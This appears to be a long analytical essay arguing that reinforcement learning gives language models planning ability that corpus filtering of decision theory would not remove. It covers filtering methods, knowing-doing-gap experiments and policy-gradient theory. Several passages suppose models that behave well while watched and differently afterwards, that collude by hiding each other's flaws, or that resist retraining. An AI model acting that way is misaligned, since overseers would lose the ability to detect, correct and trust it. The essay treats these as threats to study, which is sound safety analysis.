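# Reinforcement learning as a source of planning ability that filtering the training text does not remove

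## The filtering proposal and the argument against it

Corpus filtering is the removal of chosen documents or passages from a language model's training text so that the model does not learn what they contain. Researchers have mostly tried it on hazardous facts, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Some writers on AI safety would go further and filter out subjects that could help a model act strategically against the people in charge of it. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, looks like one of those subjects. But developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. If this teaches a model to plan, a model trained without texts on decision theory may plan about as well as one trained with them.

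Decision theory here includes the study of choices made in sequence, which covers expected utility (weighting the value of each outcome by its probability), dynamic programming (solving a long problem by working back from its end), optimal control (steering a system over time to optimize a chosen measure) and the theory of reinforcement learning.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers used to calculate, from a stretch of text, the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers adjust the numbers in stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents these stages for six open models in unusual detail. The largest of the six is the example used here.

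Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The K2 Team trained its model to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. A model gets most of its knowledge at this stage. It learns facts because they make the next token easier to predict, so removing the right documents can leave a real gap in what it knows.

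Mid-training uses the same training task as pretraining but different text. For the K2 model, it meant about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including much longer documents and transcripts of AI agents calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now include such a stage, and that ordinary pretraining text contains almost no transcripts of this kind. One of its comparisons gave three models identical later training and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The model with no mid-training solved 59.7% of the problems, the one mid-trained on software text without transcripts solved 60.5%, and the one whose mid-training text included a small share of transcripts solved 63.5%. Filtering only the pretraining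 corpus therefore leaves the mid-training text unfiltered, and that text contains the most direct examples of multi-step work that a model reads.

Reinforcement learning happens in post-training, the final stage. The K2 Team trained separate versions of the model for five kinds of work, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each version acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a sealed-off computer. A verifier scored the outcome, and the team updated the model to favour whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the five versions into one and closed the remaining gaps with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on demonstrations.

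*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop: sample responses from the model, give each a numerical reward, and adjust the model towards the responses that scored higher. Where a program can check the answer, the reward is typically a single yes or no for the entire response. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the final result in this way, without showing the model an example of how to reach it. It has also become a larger source of new ability. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report for 2026 finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

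### How a filter works

The most fully described filter, from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), was built to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. The team first had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the topic, then used a simple program to search the whole corpus for those terms. The program sent documents with two or more of the terms, fewer than one in ten, to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material. The filter dropped documents that scored above a threshold, and the team trained new models from scratch on what was left. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the pretraining corpus.

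Anthropic has run a similar comparison for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, using pairs of models that differed only in whether their training text had been filtered. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes classifiers that pick out single tokens, so a developer can remove one paragraph without discarding the whole document.

Filtering affects what a model learns from its training text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use the missing information when someone supplies it in the prompt.

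### Designs that rely on ignorance

The idea that an AI system might be safer if it doesn't know certain things is older than these filters. In "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply it to knowledge of people. They imagine a system that designs a city's transit network, and reviewers who inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows nothing about what the reviewers like, a design that looks good to them is decent evidence of a good design. But the design may look good only because the system had a detailed model of the reviewers and fitted the design to their approval. A good psychological model also makes it much easier to manipulate people or hide things from them. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a system built to predict humans may end up containing agent-like parts,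 since humans are agents, though they think the extra risk from this is small.

Filtering has acknowledged drawbacks. It is hard to see how people could make good use of a system that doesn't understand what they want, and even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever set it.

Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a design called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was not reasoning about anything else. Such a model might help to develop nanotechnology or work out how proteins fold, and without a complex model of human behaviour it would be much worse at deceiving people. Hubinger thought the restriction was not enough. A system that reasons only about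 its technical problems could still create other models that reason about more than that, and he thought that the best possible STEM AI would probably acquire instrumental goals at odds with human interests.

Neither text proposes removing decision theory, and read literally, both leave it in, since a theorem about optimal sequential choice is mathematics and optimal control is engineering. Kumar and Garrabrant even cite agent foundations as an example of safety research that can be done without human models. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, and decision theory is central to it.

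Two later proposals come closer. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), a blog post, starts from the facts a model would need to deceive its overseers: that it is in training, how the training works, what the overseers look for, and how to recognise real deployment. The post's bluntest remedy is to cut machine-learning papers from the corpus, along with LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that carry much of the discussion of AI safety. This would also remove a good deal of decision theory as a by-product, because both sites discuss it at length and machine-learning papers include the theory of reinforcement learning. The other proposal, Noema's *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, would keep behavioural economics and the neuroscience of decision-making away from AI models. It targets knowledge of how human choices go wrong, such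 as loss aversion and present bias, which is nearly the opposite of a theory of how an ideal agent chooses.

No published proposal appears to single out decision theory, but filtering it is a natural extension of these ideas. The theory explains when to give up a small gain now for a larger one later, and when to gather information before acting. A model planning to behave well under observation and differently afterwards would face this kind of problem. There is also a more unusual concern about copies. Decision theories disagree on whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a copy of it will choose. Under some of them, a model reviewing work by another instance of itself might keep quiet about a flaw, expecting the other instance to do the same. Filtering seems at first to remove little that a model designing enzymes would need, since it has little use for philosophers'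 puzzles about prediction and choice. A model that designs aircraft would lose more, because control theory is part of the job.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on such a filter runs as follows.

1. Outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens whatever sequences of actions succeed, and it needs no description of why they succeed.
2. On tasks that take many steps, this produces planning ability: the capacity to choose present actions for their later consequences, so as to reach a goal in situations the model has not seen before.
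3. That ability does not depend on decision theory being in the corpus.
4. Explicit theory adds little to practical planning.

Therefore, filtering decision theory out of the corpus would do little to limit planning.

Suppose a model is trained to repair software and earns a reward only if the program passes its tests at the end. In some attempts it edits the code at once. In others it first spends several steps reproducing the fault, which repairs nothing but shows where the fault lies. If these attempts succeed more often, training makes the model more likely to reproduce the fault first. A decision theorist would say that the model has learned to gather information when the benefit outweighs the effort of getting it. This principle need not be stated anywhere in the training, and the model need not be able to state it.

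Each premise faces a serious objection. The claim that reward strengthens whatever works is limited by Clay and colleagues' finding that, when only complete success counts, a model that almost never produces the desired behaviour gets no reward to learn from. A sceptic can also deny that the result is planning, and say that the model has only become more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do, or has acquired routines that fail in unfamiliar situations. The ability may not be independent of the corpus either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) holds that mid-training instils the habits of checking, backtracking and splitting a goal into subgoals, and that reinforcement learning only amplifies them. Finally, theory may be more valuable than the argument assumes, because a model may need it most in rare or novel decisions, where it has had no practice.

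The objection from mid-training is probably the most important of these, but it is easy to overstate. A corpus can teach planning through texts that state the theory of good decisions and through the far larger number of texts in which somebody plans something. Even if reinforcement learning cannot get started without the examples, it may not need the theory. A filter aimed at decision theory would remove textbooks on dynamic programming but leave project schedules, chess commentaries and accounts of military campaigns. Developers are also deliberately adding examples. The K2 Team judged that web text rarely shows behaviours such as planning under constraints, so it had a language model write 290 million documents of plans with risks, timelines and fixed budgets, totalling about 900 billion tokens. A larger set shows particular modes of reasoning, including game theory. To defeat the conclusion,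 an objector would have to show either that the theory contributes something the examples cannot, or that a filter could remove the examples too and still leave a useful model.

The 2023 blog post considered a related difficulty, that a sufficiently intelligent system might infer whatever the filter had removed. It replied that nobody knows this for sure, that a filter seems unlikely to have no effect, and that filtering has little downside. This is a fair reply to the concern about inference, but it is weaker against learning by practice, because a model that improves by trial and error does not have to reconstruct the missing theory.

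The conclusion applies only to systems that receive this kind of training. It would not apply to a model that had only ever predicted text, and the contents of the corpus would matter much more for such a model. Hubinger's description of STEM AI does not specify whether training on abstract problems means reading solved problems or attempting unsolved ones for a reward. The conclusion would apply in the second case, because a long proof or an engineering design is a multi-step task like any other. To avoid human models, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in a procedurally generated virtual world instead of on human text and video. This points towards learning by acting, which is the kind of training the argument is about.

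The conclusion is also about capability, not goals. A model that plans well may have no aim beyond its current task, and the four premises don't establish whether it has one or which decision theory it acts on. *Decision theory guarding is sufficient for scheming*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that an AI with long-term goals might resist training that would change its decision theory, for the same reason it might resist a change to its goals. That would be a problem whether or not the model had ever read about decision theory. The argument also doesn't count against older uses of filtering, such as removing text about which mutations help a virus spread, because a model won't learn that from practice at repairing software, even though such practice may well teach it to plan before acting.

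## Explaining good decisions and making them

Explicit competence is the ability to state, explain and apply on request a theory of good decisions. Implicit competence is making good decisions in practice, whether or not one can state the theory that describes them. A language model can explain the theory correctly and still decide badly. The argument against filtering relies on this difference, because a filter removes text that explains decisions, while the worry is about models that make them well.

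An exam on decision theory tests explicit competence. It might ask a model to state the rule of expected utility, or to calculate how much a weather forecast is worth to a farmer choosing a crop, and the examiner grades only the written answer. Testing implicit competence requires multi-step tasks graded only on results. The tasks must be new to the model, because a memorised routine would be enough to pass familiar ones. There must also be many of them, because one good result may be luck. The model's score then needs to be compared with others, usually those of an agent that acts at random and the best known method.

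Some examination questions have an action as their answer, such as "Given these past results, which option does the theory recommend?" Such a question becomes a test of implicit competence once the choice takes effect and changes what the model faces next.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have argued over a similar distinction for 80 years. Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, separated knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He argued against the view that acting intelligently means consulting the right truths and then applying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Knowledge How* sets out his main arguments. One is that facts don't seem to be enough, since no set of truths would turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one as soon as he heard them. Another is that the view leads to a regress, because considering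 a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly. If every intelligent act required considering a rule first, considering that rule intelligently would require considering another, and nobody could ever begin.

Decision theory has a similar regress. Someone who wants to maximise expected utility must first decide which outcomes to list and when to stop calculating. If they use the theory to decide this, they face the same questions about the new calculation.

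Ryle's opponents, known as intellectualists, hold that skill is a kind of knowledge of facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that one could swim that way oneself. Intellectualists escape Ryle's regress by denying that using knowledge always takes a separate deliberate act. A driver who knows that the light is red brakes without first deciding to think about it. But a beginner can watch a swimmer, learn from an instructor that this is a way to swim, and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists commonly reply that the beginner knows the right fact but not in a "practical" form. Critics find this obscure. Carlotta Pavese suggests that a practical form resembles a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the system can already carry out.

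The dispute matters less for filtering than one might expect, because on either view deleting a textbook doesn't delete what practice would teach. If Ryle is right, the textbook doesn't contain the skill, and if the intellectualists are right, it contains the facts but not the practical form, which takes time and practice to acquire. But both views allow that a textbook might make the practice go faster.

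The philosophers do agree that being able to do something is not enough for knowing how to do it. In Katherine Hawley's example, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. He doesn't mind the smoke, but he hates the way she unconsciously taps the cigarette packet. She annoys him every time, but she doesn't know how to annoy him. This is another reason to test implicit competence on unfamiliar tasks, since a success that depends on an accident of one setting should disappear in another.

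### Four combinations in one problem

A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, shows how explaining good decisions and making them can be separate abilities. An agent faces a row of buttons. Each gives random rewards around an average the agent doesn't know, and the agent has, say, 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. Pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far brings in reward now, while pressing another might reveal a better one.

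A standard solution is an algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives the formula. At each step the agent scores every button as

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the current step and n is how often the agent has pressed that button. Then it presses the button with the highest score. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the agent learns more about a button. An untried button has an infinite score, so UCB tries everything once before repeating anything. Researchers measure failure by regret, the reward an agent loses by not pressing the best button every time. UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and in the long run no algorithm can beat that rate.

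An agent that acts at random can neither explain good decisions nor make them. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used such an agent as the lower bound in their experiments and UCB as the upper bound.

The team also trained Gemma2, a family of small open models from Google, on recorded games played by UCB. One version of the training text included a written calculation of the scores before every press. The resulting model could both explain good decisions and make them, at least for this one algorithm, since it produced the reasoning and matched UCB's regret.

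A second version of the text contained only the presses, and the model trained on it did about as well. This looks like implicit competence alone, though nobody tested the model's knowledge of the theory, and Gemma2's pretraining data probably included bandit problems. The UCB program is a clearer example because it plays extremely well and cannot answer questions, but a person who knew the theory had to write it. Agents that learn to plan without any text avoid both complications.

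Schmied and colleagues found only explicit competence in their largest model, Gemma2 27B, which has 27 billion parameters. They told it to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. In their printed example, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and no other button. It stated the algorithm correctly but calculated poorly, giving blue a score of 1.17 where the formula gives about 1.59. It did give every untried button an infinite score, but then pressed green, even though UCB picks the button with the highest score.

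In its explanation, the model wrote that green had the highest score, a few lines after writing that other buttons had infinite scores, and added that green's was "high enough to warrant another try". It described the algorithm correctly but may not have understood what an infinite score implies, so its bad choice isn't quite a case of failing to act on perfect understanding.

### The experiments on Gemma2

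Researchers call this failure the knowing-doing gap. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a model being able to write a correct solution, even the correct algorithm, but not carry it out. Schmied and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, set out to measure the gap and test whether reinforcement learning helps.

The experiments used three kinds of task. In the first, a multi-armed bandit, the model chose among 5, 10 or 20 buttons for 50 steps. In the second, a contextual bandit, it recommended films to users after reading their age, job and tastes, so the best choice depended on the user. The third was tic-tac-toe, written as rows of digits, where a move changes the position the player faces next. The models were Gemma2 2B, 9B and 27B.

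Before any extra training, all three models stopped exploring too soon. With 10 buttons, the 9B and 27B models tried about 65% of them in 50 steps, and the 2B model tried 40%. The 2B model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, even when that action earned low rewards. The 27B model mostly did not do this, but it was still greedy, returning to the best button it had found so far.

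The team measured the gap on the 27B model, over 64 games of 50 steps. They counted the model's reasoning as correct if it gave the highest UCB score to the button that actually had it. They classed a press as optimal if it went to the button with the highest UCB score, greedy if it went to the best of the buttons already tried, and "other" if it was neither. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time, and in those cases the model made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the optimal one 21%. The paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere (64% for the greedy share in its introduction and 89% for correct reasoning in its appendix), but the gap is large on any of them.

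The gap is also narrower than it sounds, because most of it comes from one repeated error, failing to press an untried button. Once the model has tried every button, the greedy choice and the optimal choice are the same, and the team counted such presses as optimal. The model can therefore make a greedy mistake only while some button remains untried. In those same situations the reasoning is easy to get right, because the model only has to notice that an untried button scores infinity.

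A press can also depart from UCB's choice without being a bad decision. Trying 20 buttons once each uses up 40% of a 50-step game, and with 20 buttons the untrained 9B and 27B models ended with less regret than UCB. Schmied and colleagues put this down to the short games, which is surely correct. Their test shows whether a model follows a theory it has just stated, but regret is the better measure of implicit competence.

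The team applied reinforcement learning to the 2B and 9B models. At each step the model wrote a short piece of reasoning and chose an action, and the training reinforced both according to the reward. A response without a valid action lost five points. Nothing in the reward referred to UCB. The bandit tasks gave a reward after every press, so only tic-tac-toe, where the reward depended on a win, draw or loss, comes close to rewarding the final outcome alone.

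Regret fell for both models. The 2B model tried 12% more of the buttons in the 10-button game, after trying fewer early in training, and it copied frequent actions less. In the film task, the untrained models barely matched random choice, while the trained 2B model performed about as well as a version of UCB built for such problems. At tic-tac-toe, the 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing.

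The trained model still explored less than UCB. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%, so exploration depended a good deal on what the designers chose to reward. When the team trained the 2B model to answer without written reasoning, it barely reached the level of an untrained model that was allowed to reason. Practice had improved a model that reasoned in writing, though that reasoning did not require a theory of bandits.

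The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence is indirect. The team measured the gap on the 27B model, trained the two smaller ones, and did not report repeating the UCB test after training. They did show that training improved the smaller models' decisions.

*PaperGuide* (2026) comes closer to the missing measurement. It applied a three-button version of the same test to a 7B model trained to read scientific papers. When its reasoning was correct, this model chose the right button 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But its reasoning was correct on only 16.5% of steps, and Qwen's on 13.7%, so most failures on this test came from incorrect reasoning rather than from not acting on correct reasoning.

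### The gap in newer models

Gemma2 dates from 2024, and newer models are far more capable. Most of the 2026 studies also test whether a model that has understood its situation then acts well in it, rather than whether it acts on a theory of decisions.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) put four models in charge of an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems such as blocked ports, failing suppliers and surges in demand came and went, and each week the model had to explain its thinking before placing an order. All four models noticed 84–88% of the problems, typically within a week, but their scores differed widely. On a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign and 1 is a program that calculates probabilities from the same information, GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23. The last two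 therefore did worse than the simple rule, even though they had noticed most of the problems.

Models sometimes reacted too little to a problem they had correctly identified, and sometimes too much. In one game Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that a port was blocked but declined to order more because 104 units were already on their way, though those units were stuck behind the blockage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified a two-week canal closure and bought so much protection against it that the costs continued long after the canal reopened. Deb and Krishnan found that 24–34% of correctly diagnosed weeks still ended with empty shelves. They warn against ranking models by this figure, because a shortage may result from an order placed weeks before, and the problems that are easiest to notice tend to be the worst ones. The program that sets the top of the scale had the true probabilities of each kind of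 trouble, while the models had only a description in words.

Reasoning before acting appears to close much of the gap between explaining good decisions and making them. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared GPT-6.1, which reasons first, with 17 fast systems, which pick an action in one step without writing any reasoning. In one experiment, the model received a short list of rules and a record of events, and had to apply the first rule whose condition held. JEV, one of the fast systems, chose correctly 79% of the time from the record alone, even though it could answer questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly. It reached 97% when its own answers were added to the record, and 100% when a plain list of the facts, including irrelevant ones, replaced the record. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 93% of the time from the record alone. There were only 26 cases out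 of 1,200 in which it read all the relevant facts correctly but chose wrongly.

As in the UCB test, the model in that experiment has an explicit procedure and must follow it. On this evidence, a strong reasoning model no longer has much trouble doing so. In Li and colleagues' more realistic tasks, 85% of the GPT-6.1 choices marked wrong came after it had answered every factual question correctly, which would suggest that it still struggles to use what it has read. But when the team worked out the consequences of each choice in three simulated environments, between 34% and 96% of these supposed mistakes were as good as the official answer.

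In the realistic tasks, the fast systems often lacked the next subgoal. In a simulated household, giving JEV more facts raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while telling it what to try to achieve next raised it by 16 points. Choosing a subgoal is a large part of planning, and a system still has to do it even with a more accurate description of the room.

Two studies looked for the same separation inside models. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find a key and a door on a small grid. They used its internal activity to estimate where it believed it was and which positions it preferred, then calculated how much value its moves lost according to those estimates. Reasoning reduced the loss from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the estimate of its position became less precise. These numbers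 are rough, since the inferred preferences predicted fewer than half of the model's moves in new positions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka (2026) studied games in which players lack some information and found that acting optimally on the beliefs decoded from the models would have improved the models' results in about 95% of games.

Work on laboratory science gives a reason to be careful with the phrase "knowing-doing gap". In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to choose a series of experiments. The models wrote about the need to explore in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet kept proposing experiments close to ones they had already seen. Akke and colleagues found that the models did act on the intention to explore, but were bad at finding the options they had most to learn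 about. They therefore reject the reading that the models knew they should explore and didn't. Removing the record of earlier experiments restored exploration. The models knew the general principle but lacked the skill to apply it, which is close to what Ryle said about the stupid player.

### What the separation proves

These results show that explicit competence is not sufficient for good decisions. Gemma2 27B could state UCB but didn't follow it, and the models in Akke and colleagues' study could recommend exploration but didn't explore well. Explicit competence may still be necessary, in the way that knowing the rules of chess is necessary but not sufficient for playing well.

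Showing that decision theory is unnecessary requires an agent that decides well without it. The trained Gemma2 models are weak evidence for this. They improved through reward, without being taught about bandit problems, but they had already gone through ordinary pretraining and may have drawn on what they read there. None of these experiments compared a model that had read decision theory with one that had not.

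*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a model can get around the gap between explaining an algorithm and following it by writing the algorithm as a program and letting a computer run it. Gemma2 27B pressed the wrong button after describing UCB, but a model that can use a computer could turn the same description into a dozen lines of code and press the button the code selects. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites work in which building a classical exploration algorithm into a model's procedure was much more effective than relying on prompting alone. Explicit knowledge of an algorithm may therefore be more useful to an agent with tools than the Gemma2 results suggest.

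Exam questions are a reasonable way to test a filter that removes facts about viruses, because the facts are the hazard. A filter that removes decision theory could cause a model to fail every question about expected utility without affecting its ability to plan, so its developers would have to measure planning on unfamiliar tasks, both before and after reinforcement learning.

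## How rewarding outcomes trains a sequence of decisions

The first premise of the argument against filtering is that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever works, without any account of why it works. This is easy to accept for a single choice, where rewarding a press of the green button makes that press more likely. But in a task of 50 steps, the reward arrives only at the end, and the decisive step may have come near the beginning. The mathematics of reinforcement learning explains how that reward can train the early steps and when it can't.

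### The terms, in a small example

Suppose an agent first chooses A or B. B ends the task and succeeds with probability 0.3. A leads to a second choice between C, which always fails, and D, which always succeeds. The best plan is to choose A and then D.

A state is the situation in which the agent chooses, and an action is one of the options available in that state. The return is the total reward from some point onwards. In this task it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In longer tasks, researchers often multiply each later reward by a power of a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. A policy gives each action a probability in each state. Here p is the probability of A, and q is the probability of D after A. An agent that starts with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 succeeds 20% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

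*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines two further quantities that most of the theory relies on. The value of a state is the average return a policy earns starting from that state. The Q-value of an action in that state is the average return from taking the action once and then following the policy. The advantage is the Q-value minus the value, and it measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

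In the example, the first state has a value of 0.2. Action B has a Q-value of 0.3, and action A has a Q-value of 0.1 because the agent usually chooses C next. A's advantage is therefore −0.1, even though A is the first step of the best plan. Q-values depend on what the policy will do later, so they change as the policy improves.

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. For a model that works with tools, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats a whole response as one action. The state then includes an environment that is only partly visible to the model, such as the files on a computer.

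### The policy gradient and GRPO

A policy gradient method changes the model's adjustable numbers, written θ, in the direction that raises the average return J most steeply:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here τ is a trajectory (one complete attempt), and R(τ) is its return. π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action it took at step t, and the ∇ log term is the direction of change that makes this action more likely. E is an average over attempts. The model attempts the task, and the method then makes every action the model took more likely, in proportion to the return.

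The formula contains no term for how the environment works. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, such as the chance that a web page loads. θ affects only the policy's probabilities, so the environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient. Developers have to run the environment and check the result, but they don't have to explain either to the model, which is the first premise.

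Returns vary a lot from one attempt to the next, so in practice developers subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out that this estimate typically comes from a second model about as large as the first. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaces the second model with other attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of attempts, a verifier gives each one a reward rᵢ, and the advantage of each attempt is

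Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the failed ones. Clipping limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Training usually also penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

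If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a comma gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

### The Bellman equation

A textbook on sequential decisions would solve the task with the Bellman optimality equation:

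Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Under the best policy, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action a′ in the next state s′, averaged over chance. Exactly one set of Q-values satisfies the equation. Chi and colleagues explain that you can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. When a task has a definite end, it is simpler to use backward induction, which starts at the end and works backwards. D is worth 1, so A is also worth 1 (ignoring the discount), while B is worth only 0.3.

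A policy gradient method never does this calculation. But any policy that earns the highest possible return from every state has Q-values that satisfy the Bellman equation, regardless of how the policy was produced. Training that keeps improving the return until no improvement is possible must therefore end at such a policy, so a model can come to satisfy the equation without finding it in any text.

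*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that policy gradient methods find an optimal policy under strict conditions. The policy must have a separate adjustable number for every action in every state, the gradients must be exact, and training must sometimes start from each state. Even then, the theorem guarantees an optimal policy only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long training takes. It also doesn't cover unfamiliar situations, because what the policy learns in one state has no effect on its choices in another. A language model uses the same numbers in all states, which is why it might plan well in new ones, but also why the theorem doesn't apply to it.

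The penalty for moving away from a reference model changes the equation slightly. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) works backwards from the final reward, one token at a time, and finds that under the best policy a partial answer s is worth

F(s) = β ln E[ e^(R/β) | s ]

where β is the strength of the penalty and the average runs over the ways an earlier copy of the model would finish the answer. With a very weak penalty, F(s) approaches the reward of the best possible ending, as in Bellman's equation. With a very strong one, it approaches the average reward of the endings the earlier copy would have written. Training with a penalty therefore aims at a compromise between planning optimally and carrying on as before.

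Some methods do use a Bellman equation explicitly. *ShiQ* (2025) derives a way of training language models from one. Even then, engineers who know the theory put the equation in the training program. That program isn't part of the text the model is trained on, so filtering the text doesn't affect the equation.

### Learning the later choice first

The policy gradient for the choice between A and B has an exact formula. The model's preference between two options depends on the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the softmax formula turns into probabilities. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the gradient for each option is the product of how often the policy reaches the state, how likely it is to choose the option, and the option's advantage.

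The policy always reaches the first choice, so the gradient for A is 1 × 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05. It reaches the second choice half the time, so the gradient for D is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = +0.045. In general the two gradients are

for A: p(1 − p)(q − 0.3)

for D: pq(1 − q)

The first update makes A less likely and D more likely. The policy drifts towards B until q reaches 0.3, when A and B are equally good and p has fallen to about 0.33. After that A is better, so p recovers and both probabilities rise towards 1. The success rate never falls. It goes from 20% at the start to 30% at the turning point and then towards 100%. The agent learns the later choice before the earlier one, the same order as backward induction, although the training program includes no backward reasoning.

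This works only if the agent keeps choosing A often enough to learn about D, which depends heavily on the starting value of q. If q starts at 0.05, p falls to about 0.05 before it recovers. If q starts at 0.02, p falls to about one in 100,000. If q starts at 0.001, p would have to fall to about e^−295, or roughly 10^−128, before recovering.

The reason is that the quantity

ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 0.4 ln(q/(1 − q)) − 0.7/(1 − q) − 0.3/q

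stays constant while the agent follows the gradient. When q is tiny, the last term is enormous (0.3/0.001 is 300). It almost disappears as q rises to 0.3, and the logarithm of p has to fall by nearly as much to compensate. In practice an agent that starts from q = 0.001 would stop choosing A, never find out that D works, and settle for succeeding 30% of the time.

The numbers are just as bad under GRPO. With groups of eight attempts and p still at 0.5, B succeeds at least once in 73% of groups, while A followed by D appears in about one group in 250.

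Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that a similar problem can build up over a long task. They built a chain of states, each with at most three actions, where the best action leads to more reward only if the agent also chooses well in states nearer the end. At each main state, the probability of the best action keeps falling until the agent has nearly mastered the state two places nearer the end. If mastering that later state takes time T, mastering the earlier one takes at least roughly T to the power of 1.5, so a long chain can take exponential time or worse, even with exact gradients. They made the chain difficult on purpose, setting the rewards for stopping early just high enough to mislead the agent, so the result describes the worst case rather than a typical task.

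The natural policy gradient, a different update rule, avoids much of the delay by rescaling each update so that the agent learns as quickly about rare states and actions as about common ones. Li and colleagues point out that the number of updates it needs doesn't grow with the number of states, and that it underlies PPO, the method that GRPO's formula is modelled on. In the A/B task with q = 0.001, an exact natural gradient would let p fall only to about 0.19 before A recovered.

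That figure holds only if the agent already knows D's advantage. A real agent learns this only by trying D, which it at first does about once in 2,000 attempts. A better update rule lets the agent learn more from each success but can't produce the first one. Clay and colleagues found this limit in language models.

### Credit over long tasks

Real tasks involve many more than two choices. In Zhang's example, agents repairing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent makes a fatal mistake at turn 3 and does everything else correctly, the update lowers the probability of dozens of good actions along with the bad one. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on this problem in language models, published between January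 2024 and July 2026.

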